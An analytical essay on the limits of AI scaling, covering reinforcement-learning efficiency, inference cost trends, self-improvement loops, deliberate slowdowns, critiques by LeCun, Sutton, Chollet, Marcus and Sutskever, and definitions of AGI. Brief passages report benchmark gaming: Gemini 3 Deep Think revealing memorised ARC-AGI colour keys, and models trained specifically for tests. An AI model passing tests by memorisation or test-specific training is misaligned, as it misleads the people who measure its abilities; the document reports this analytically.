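The first reasoning models wrote about 10,000 tokens per attempt, so a pass or fail mark gave them at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Pretraining on that many tokens would supply about 3 million bits, while the mark supplies at most one. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. A model learning to run month-long projects from a pass or fail mark would get at most one bit for each simulated month.

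Ord notes that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn far less from pretraining than the ceiling allows. He adds that a developer can give marks for partial success, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The argument therefore makes it likely that reinforcement learning is expensive, but does not establish how expensive.

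Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Later OpenAI models fitted the same pattern. The step from o1 to o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute and improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

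These gains cost developers little because reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training computation. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased the computation used for reinforcement learning a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by a million. For xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further gains became expensive.

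One forecast from early 2026 was that the doubling time for time horizons, then about 3.5 months, would return to its old value of seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the budget. The slowdown did not happen in 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The forecast has another year to run, and its failure so far does not refute Ord. Pretraining sped up at OpenAI just when reinforcement learning was supposed to slow down, and AI began to do more of the research, so these may have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning. Still, predictions of the pace of AI progress in 2026 that relied on the limits of reinforcement learning were wrong.

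Ord's numbers also rest on little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original charts, so outsiders have to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scales than o1, a newer method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost, so its early models probably show the method at its least efficient.

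### The falling cost of a given score

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. Longer reasoning raises the cost of every use, and a developer cannot spread that cost over more customers as it can training costs. If progress depended on ever longer reasoning, the best models would become too expensive for most work.

The cost of reaching a given score, however, falls fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04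 cents a question.

If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, a result that takes 100 times as much inference compute as its predecessor will cost what the predecessor originally did in less than two years. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score. The decline slows from 66% a quarter to 32% a quarter two years later. The lower rate is equivalent to a 4.7-fold fall each year, at which a 100-fold fall takes three years.

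Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about threefold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and of 10- to 1,000-fold in the price per token at a fixed level of performance. The Epoch figure also has a bias. Epoch warns, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that a good score is not the same as useful work. A small model trained to pass GPQA may be a poor substitute for o3 in a laboratory.

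A stricter reply to Ord would show that new abilities arrive at an affordable price, since making old ones cheaper doesn't advance the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has some evidence of this. It recalculated the growth of time horizons under a series of cost limits, and the doubling time was around three months even under the tightest limit. This may overstate progress at a fixed cost, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. But a tight cost limit should have slowed the trend if progress had depended on developers spending ever more on inference.

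### Diminishing returns in AI research

Better methods are the standard answer to every shortage described so far, and developers increasingly use AI to look for them. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that this loop, in which AI improves AI, can sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. Naam calculates from the best current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

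Suppose, as a simple model, that new chips and human ideas improve AI by one unit. The better AI then does research that adds r units, that improvement leads to another r² units, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r). At r = 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's contribution would add only 11% to 25% to the gains from chips and human ideas.

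METR's figures for Anthropic, published some weeks after Naam's essay, imply a stronger loop. If AI raised the company's pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, r in this model would be nearly 0.4, and the loop would have to be a little over two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. METR's estimate of AI's share is very uncertain, and the year in which a company first adopts a powerful tool may not be typical. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the part of AI research that can be automated is too narrow, which is one reason to expect less from later years.

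With either value of r, the loop amplifies progress from other sources but cannot replace it. If new chips and human ideas stopped coming, the gains from AI's own research would shrink with each round. Naam argues against a sudden explosion but does not predict a plateau, and expects AI to keep improving very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology.

### Slowdowns that people choose

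Developers may also choose to slow down before data, chips or money run short. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to propose this. Free Press Journal reports that under his plan, companies would commit not to go below an agreed loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* links the proposal to a similar call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier".

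If the companies set the first limit at 0.70, near where Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to that limit in less than five months at the rate since February 2026, and then stay there. On a chart, this would look much the same as running out of text, or as a method reaching its irreducible loss (E in the scaling law) at 0.70. To tell these apart, one would need to know whether the companies had left computing power unused and whether their small experimental runs were still improving as the scaling law predicts.

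Governments could cause the same plateau by restricting chips or the size of training runs. The votes against data centres are a mixed case, because voters chose the restriction, but for developers it means a shortage of sites and power.

A deliberate slowdown could end much more abruptly than one caused by a shortage. A developer that lacks electricity has to wait for new power stations, but one observing a limit can resume as soon as the limit is lifted. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, the first models after it could be much better than the last ones before it.

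## The case that current systems lack an ability that scaling cannot supply

More text, chips or money would relieve any of the shortages described so far, but Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever think this would not be enough. Each believes that people have an ability which present training does not produce at any scale, though they disagree about what it is. LeCun and Sutton have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released ChatGPT. They doubt the present method, but they do not doubt that machines can match people. Sutskever expects that AI will one day do everything we can do, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* reports.

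### LeCun: a model of the physical world

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company in Paris. In *World Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides, he notes that AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He attributes this to the lack of a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). An agent with a world model can compare actions before trying any of them.

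LeCun does not think developers can get a world model by generating video the way language models generate text. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, and a model must predict the next frame with the smallest average squared error in its pixels. Its best prediction is a half-bright ball on each side, which never happens. A language model avoids this by giving every possible next word its own probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Modern video generators produce sharp pictures, but LeCun says they invent plausible details (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

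His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder f turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the system makes its predictions about representations instead of pixels. In a simple version, training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)

where x and x′ are related observations, such as two photographs of one scene, and E is the average over many such pairs. Without the term Ω, the encoder could give every observation the same representation and achieve an error of zero without learning anything. Ω rules this out, for example by requiring each number to vary across observations and to be uncorrelated with the others. In the case of the ball, the representation can record that it has left the ridge and omit the side.

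For planning, a predictor also takes an action as input and computes the next representation. The agent uses the predictor to simulate sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result best meets its goal within set safety limits. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, and a robot using the model moved unfamiliar objects.

LeCun also argues that text is too narrow a source. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has received 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves over 16,000 waking hours, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. But most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from each source.

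LeCun's most recent evidence is about efficiency. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders on pairs of texts describing the same scene, then checked whether the texts an encoder places close together match the pictures a separate image model places close together. Their encoder matched the image model as well after 21.6 million training samples as next-word prediction did after 900 million, about 42 times as many. With more data, an encoder of 109 million parameters shared 18.4% of its nearest neighbours with the image model, compared with 15.4% for a language model of 72 billion.

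The paper compares representations, and the small encoder can't write code or hold a conversation. Its theory also leaves out world models that predict the results of actions. Language models did come to resemble the image model more as they grew, though they needed far more resources to do so. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that next-word prediction is wasteful than that it can't work.

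In April 2026, LeCun dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". But in June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". His startup, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion and is aiming at industrial control, robotics and health care. He thinks that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI.

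### Sutton: learning from one's own experience

Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He told Patel that he considers reinforcement learning "basic AI". A language model learns from records of what people said and did. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, but they choose the tasks and how to score them, and the learning stops when they release the model.

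Rich Sutton's case against scaling rests on the "big world" hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed set out in a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). It holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. For example, a delivery robot might be able to remember only 100 streets in a city of 100,000. No 100 streets chosen in advance will serve it everywhere, but it can do well wherever it is if it keeps relearning the streets around it. It would still have to do this with ten times the memory. Sutton and Javed therefore argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that an agent must keep updating its approximations of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulator is also far simpler than the world.

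One can object that a robot with a good map doesn't need to memorise streets, and that language models can likewise look things up. Sutton's argument depends on the further claim that looking something up cannot replace learning it. This is plausible for a skill like riding a bicycle, but much less so for facts like street names.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026 to build such an agent. *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) describes a design in which every part learns continually and each weight has its own adjustable learning rate. The agent also invents its own subtasks. For example, a household robot might notice that doors can be open or closed, set itself the task of opening one, learn how to do it and what usually follows, and then use "open the door" as a single step in longer plans. The long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, roughly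 the power a human brain uses. Sutton estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence.

### Chollet: acquiring new skills efficiently

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If one chess player reaches a given standard after 1,000 games and another after a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Adding training data makes a model more skilled without necessarily making it learn more efficiently. Chollet therefore considers even very high scores on familiar kinds of task poor evidence of intelligence.

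Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, which he has pursued since 2025 at a company called Ndea. Given the examples 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 10 → 21, the system would look for a short program that fits them all, in this case "double the number and add one". Three examples are enough because a program either fits them exactly or fails. The search is difficult because 50 possible operations allow 50⁵, or about 310 million, five-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice at each step to five operations, only 3,125 would remain. He therefore keeps deep learning to guide the search.

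*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's claim that OpenAI set back progress toward human-level AI by five to ten years. Chollet said this in 2024, before reasoning models, and it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

### Marcus: symbols and rules

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that the mind applies rules to variables and that ordinary neural networks do not learn to do this reliably. In one of his early experiments, a network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it output 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "the output equals the input", which holds for any number. Training the network on more even numbers would not have helped, because they all also fit the rule that the output ends in 0. Today's models copy odd numbers easily, but Marcus thinks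 they still fail in cases far enough from their training data.

Marcus would build hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, in which neural networks handle perception and learning while explicit symbolic programs store facts and apply rules exactly. Current AI agents already write and run computer code, which is a symbolic system in this sense. He can fairly count that as support for hybrids, but it also means developers can add symbolic programs to a language model without starting again.

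The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and concludes that AI could not have done it alone. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, he argues, nobody would have needed the mathematician. This is a fair point about the AI of November 2026, but it does not show whether a larger model of the same kind would need less guidance, which is the question in the scaling dispute.

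### Sutskever: reliable generalisation

Sutskever did as much as anyone to show that scaling works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him dividing recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He thinks computers are now so big that the field must return to research.

In a conversation with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has a worse career than a student who did well after only 100 hours. More practice of the same kind would not make a model like the second student. This would explain how a model can do brilliantly on a test and then introduce a new bug when asked to fix one.

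Sutskever has kept secret what he would build instead. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 and told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI in July 2026, and infers that Nvidia must be reasonably certain SSI is making progress. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, so the investment is weaker evidence of progress than Xataka suggests. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that SSI had a model whose weights change as it reads. If so, Sutskever's remedy would be much like Sutton's.

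### Where the diagnoses conflict

In his slides, LeCun advises other scientists to abandon reinforcement learning, except for correcting the agent when a plan does not go as predicted. Sutton regards reinforcement learning as the foundation of the field. Their designs are closer than this disagreement suggests, since Sutton's agent also plans with a world model. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik even propose combining learning by observation with learning by action, using a controller to switch between them. They agree with Sutton that a model learns essentially nothing after developers deploy it.

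Sutton and Marcus disagree about whether to build human ways of thinking into AI. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking. Marcus wants to build in machinery for using rules because he thinks human thinking depends on it. LeCun prefers world models that, unlike explicit rules, are differentiable, meaning that small changes in their numbers produce smooth changes in their predictions.

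Chollet and LeCun also disagree about what people are good at. Chollet thinks people's great strength is learning from very little. LeCun's count of bytes implies that a learner driver has already had an enormous amount of visual experience, so the 20 hours in the car are only the last part of the training. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues judge intelligence, as Chollet does, by how fast a system learns, but they reject even his view that human intelligence is general in a limited sense. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who is bad at chess by the standard of computers. They would give up generality as a goal and aim for systems that specialise quickly.

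A language model that kept learning from its work without forgetting anything would answer much of Sutton's complaint. But it might still be unable to predict what happens in a video, need thousands of examples to learn a new game, or misapply a simple rule in an unfamiliar case. LeCun, Chollet and Marcus could all say, consistent with their own views, that the model still lacked the essential ability.

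The five diagnoses are not independent, so together they add less to the case that something is missing than five independent ones would. They mostly explain the same few observations, such as how much data models need and how oddly they fail, and a model that needed less data and failed less often would weaken all five. If each had a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 83% if they were independent, but it is lower because they overlap.

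### Surveys and Sam Altman's remark

A much larger group of researchers shared this doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what academic researchers believed in early 2025. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress since then, and it is unclear whether the respondents would have counted that as scaling or as something new. The much smaller AI100 panel of November 2026 leaned the same way, but it did not ask the same question.

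In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to join the doubters when he said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Transformers are the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs are the networks they replaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, contrasts this with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and calls the change a significant retrenchment.

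Marcus reads too much into Altman's remark that a better architecture probably exists. The present one could still be good enough. Altman did, at least in tone, drop the suggestion that the search for new designs is over.

### The shared argument and the replies to it

For all their differences, the five make arguments of the same form:

1. Human-level AI needs some ability, A.
2. Current systems lack A.
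3. No amount of scaling would produce A.
4. Therefore, scaling alone will not reach human-level AI.

People who reject premise 1 say that a machine may do the same work in another way. A model that can't learn on the job might use a very long memory file instead, and one that learns slowly might practise on more examples than a person could see in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human abilities set the right standard for AI, which supports this reply. The reply is least convincing for work in which the examples don't exist yet, or change faster than developers can retrain the model.

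The usual reply to premise 2 is that models have A to some degree and are getting more of it. Transformer grants that language models only predict the next token, but adds that they have had to build complex representations of language to do it so well. Models have also overcome supposed limits before, including some of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Critics can reasonably answer that a model may pass a test of A without using A, provided they say beforehand which result would change their minds.

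Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because it covers models that nobody has built. Marcus's copying network is the basis for a good argument for it, because the training data fit two rules equally well and more of the same data can't distinguish between them. The big world hypothesis also gives the premise some support, since even a larger model is still small compared with the world. Critics complain that models generalise badly, but no comparable argument shows that this problem must persist with further scaling.

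Patel offers a different reply to premise 3, aimed at Sutton. Patel accepts that a language model at first learns only what a person was likely to say. But developers have since used reinforcement learning to train such models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of what people tend to say. Developers could not have started with a blank model, because it would almost never have produced a correct proof to learn from. Imitation made learning from results possible. This answers the objection that imitation is a dead end, but not the objection that models stop learning at release.

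The conclusion also applies only to scaling alone, which no leading developer relies on. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and memory to pretraining, and they could add some of what the critics propose. Even if the conclusion is right, progress may not plateau, because the capability index can keep rising without A if its benchmarks don't require A.

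## What would count as a fundamental ability and as a paradigm shift

LeCun, Sutton and the other critics make different diagnoses, but most of them could agree to one sentence: ability A is fundamental, and AI cannot have it without a paradigm shift. Anyone who asserts this is really making four claims:

1. A is a general human capacity, which many different tasks draw on.
2. Current systems lack A itself, and do not merely fail one test of it.
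3. More of the present method would not supply A.
4. Some different method would.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a critic can be right about three of them and wrong about the fourth.

### What a critic has to show

Evidence that A is a general capacity has to come from studying people, whose reasoning is less general than critics of AI tend to assume. Psychologists have known for decades that most people fail a logic puzzle when it is about letters and numbers on cards, but solve it easily when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest ARC-AGI tests, claims that AI models reason well only about subjects their training covered and that human reasoning has no such limit. A fair comparison would measure AI models against how people actually reason, including these failures.

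One failed test is not enough to show that a system lacks A, because the test may also require something else. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which one picks the missing picture in a pattern. Models did worse than most people on the pictures, but when they got the same puzzles as text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another case, an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores dropped a lot. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models probably had more trouble seeing than reasoning. That seems right for the enlarged puzzles but is less certain for the matrices, because whoever writes "three circles, one of them shaded" has already picked out the features that matter, which is part of solving the puzzle.

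A system can also pass a test without having A. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI puzzles, the ARC team gave the model grids of numbers without a colour key, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the key that ARC-AGI uses. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the correct ones. A high score might then come from practice, which the puzzles were supposed to make useless.

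A failure by today's best model is weak evidence that more of the same method would not help. A score that stays flat while models grow is stronger evidence, and a proof would be stronger still. Many of the gaps people pointed to in 2025 were shrinking. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, gave critics of current methods better evidence at the time, because the best models did only slightly better than chance.

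Critics give the least support for the claim that a different method would work. The human brain proves that some physical system can have A, but it does not show which of the proposed designs would. To show that, a critic needs a prototype that does better at A than present methods and keeps its lead as both are scaled up.

### Three lists of human abilities

A critic who says that ability A is fundamental needs a way to decide which abilities are fundamental. Psychologists have two well-known ways, and Google DeepMind added its own list in 2026.

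The older approach is to give many tests to many people and see which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember digits well also tend to remember nonsense words well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably measure one ability and the rotation test another. A century of such studies led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the model's three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

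This method finds abilities through differences between people, so it can miss abilities that everyone has. Almost every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. A test of this would show no differences between people, so the method would not identify an ability, even though a robot needs this knowledge to be useful. Scores that correlate in people also may not correlate in machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that psychologists infer from the measurements. An instrument that works on people may measure something else in a machine, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, finds that validation on humans cannot settle whether it does.

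*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply the model to AI. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores each of ten abilities out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning, 4 for working memory and none for storing new long-term memories.

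Those scores are now old, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. In October 2025, Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would reach 95 points by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that one would by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja expressed more confidence in this forecast because of newer models, but gave no new scores.

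The total also depends heavily on how one adds up the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages

M = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

where each x is the score for one ability, as a fraction of full marks. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½ weak abilities count for more, and GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches 0, GPT-5's result approaches zero because of its single zero for memory storage. People who think a strong ability can make up for a missing one should prefer the first number, and people who think A is indispensable should prefer the last. So the formula can't settle whether A is indispensable, because one has to decide that before choosing p.

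The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke looked for basic abilities in infants. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as a solid object that seems to pass through a wall. Spelke concluded from many such experiments that people begin life with a few separate systems of "core knowledge" for objects, agents and their goals, number, and the geometry of space. *ARC-AGI-3* bases its games on a similar list (lasting objects, simple geometry, basic physics and agents with intentions) and leaves out language, numerals and cultural symbols.

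Not everyone accepts that this knowledge is innate. De Freitas, in *Neuro-symbolic Algorithms and the Infant Mind*, notes that the dispute between nativists and empiricists corresponds fairly closely to the one between supporters of symbolic AI and neural networks, though the labels lose some nuance. An empiricist can agree that core knowledge is fundamental and still expect a network to learn it from enough data.

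DeepMind's list, from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. They had not scored any system when they published, partly because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create the tests.

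The three lists disagree about several abilities that matter to the dispute over scaling:

| Ability | Hendrycks's list | DeepMind's list | Core knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | One of the ten, as memory storage | Two of the ten, learning and memory | Not listed |
| Intuitive physics | Small parts of general knowledge and vision | One item of common sense, under memory | A basic system |
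| Understanding other minds | Spread over three abilities | One of the ten | A basic system |
| Metacognition | Partly, through tests for made-up answers | One of the ten | Not listed |
| Speed | One of the ten | Left out, but measured separately | Not listed |
| Moving a body | Left out | Part of generation | Not listed |

LeCun's candidate for the missing ability, an understanding of how the physical world behaves, is basic on Spelke's list, but a system could lack it and lose only a few points out of 100 on Hendrycks's. Chollet measures intelligence by how little experience a learner needs, which has no separate entry on Spelke's, Hendrycks's or DeepMind's list. DeepMind's list also omits creativity, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. So "fundamental" has no agreed meaning, and critics who call an ability fundamental have to say which tasks depend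 on it and then show that systems without it fail those tasks.

### Kuhn's paradigms and AI's

The historian Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to Kuhn, scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on puzzles that resemble an admired earlier achievement. This achievement is their shared paradigm, from which they learned what good questions and answers look like. When too many results don't fit the paradigm, scientists may adopt another one and start asking different questions. For example, chemists once explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston, and they considered it a minor problem that metals got heavier when burned. After Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen, changes in weight became central to chemistry.

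Kuhn used "paradigm" inconsistently. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, counted 21 senses of the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. AI researchers use "paradigm shift" even more loosely, mostly for any sufficiently large change of method. Khoja and Hiscott distinguish three sizes of advance, which are business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts comparable to pretrained transformers. Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which many researchers are already working on, from shifts to completely new architectures or ways of training.

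The transformer is not a clear case of a paradigm shift under Kuhn's definition. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages and judged it by the usual translation scores, which is ordinary puzzle-solving. The change Kuhn would have recognised came over the next few years, when researchers stopped building a separate model for each task and began to ask a new question, what one pretrained model could do with the right instructions. On this reading, the shift was pretraining on a very large scale, which the transformer made practical.

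Researchers disagree even more about training models to reason. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, considers AI reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models). Khoja and Hiscott rank the same advance one step lower, as a standard breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues treat reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as part of the current paradigm.

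A sceptic might have said in 2023 that language models would never reason about new problems without a paradigm shift. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 got 7 out of 10. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without the added reasoning still did badly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in March 2026. The sceptic was right by ARC Prize's standard, under which reasoning arrived with a new paradigm, but wrong by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. The two standards can give different verdicts even when everyone agrees on the facts about the models. If a paradigm shift means a change in the basic method rather than an addition to it, the second verdict is better, because developers kept the transformer and pretraining and added a stage of training that already existed in other forms.

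Suppose a model's parameters never change, but its harness, the software around it, keeps a file of notes and shows it the relevant ones each morning. It is unclear whether this system has long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strong ability to hide a weak one. They object to a similar workaround, very long inputs, because it is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like saying people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator. A file of notes would not count as a paradigm shift, so if it works well enough, the system has gained the ability without one, even though the model still lacks it.

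Both sides can claim a success by a model that writes and runs code. In mid-2026, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes the winning entry as a small open language model that plays the games by writing and running Python programs. Marcus can count this as the kind of hybrid he recommends, but connecting a model to an old programming language required no new theory of intelligence. The result supports the prediction that networks would need symbols, but not the prediction that they would need a paradigm shift.

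The same confusion surrounds continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, and Genewein and colleagues count it among the evolutions. *Continual Learning* gives the lack of it more weight, arguing that it makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict. Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe is not enough for human-level AI without such additions. So someone who says "present methods are not enough" and someone who says "no paradigm shift is needed" may expect the same thing to happen.

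### What a transformer can compute in one pass

An observed failure concerns particular models and may disappear with the next release, while a proof covers every model of a certain kind but depends on its assumptions and usually concerns inputs of unlimited length. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives an example from mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard for a method that must work on infinitely many statements, yet in 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about 60 years.

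In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the clearest formal limit on language models. It applies to a single pass, the computation a transformer does to produce one token.

1. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. All positions do this at the same time.
2. Consider a circuit made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Such a circuit can add up any quantity of short numbers in a fixed number of steps, however many numbers there are. It can therefore do the work of one layer in a fixed number of steps.
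3. A model has a fixed number of layers. If it has 100 and each takes 10 steps, the whole pass takes 1,000 steps, whether the text has ten words or ten million.

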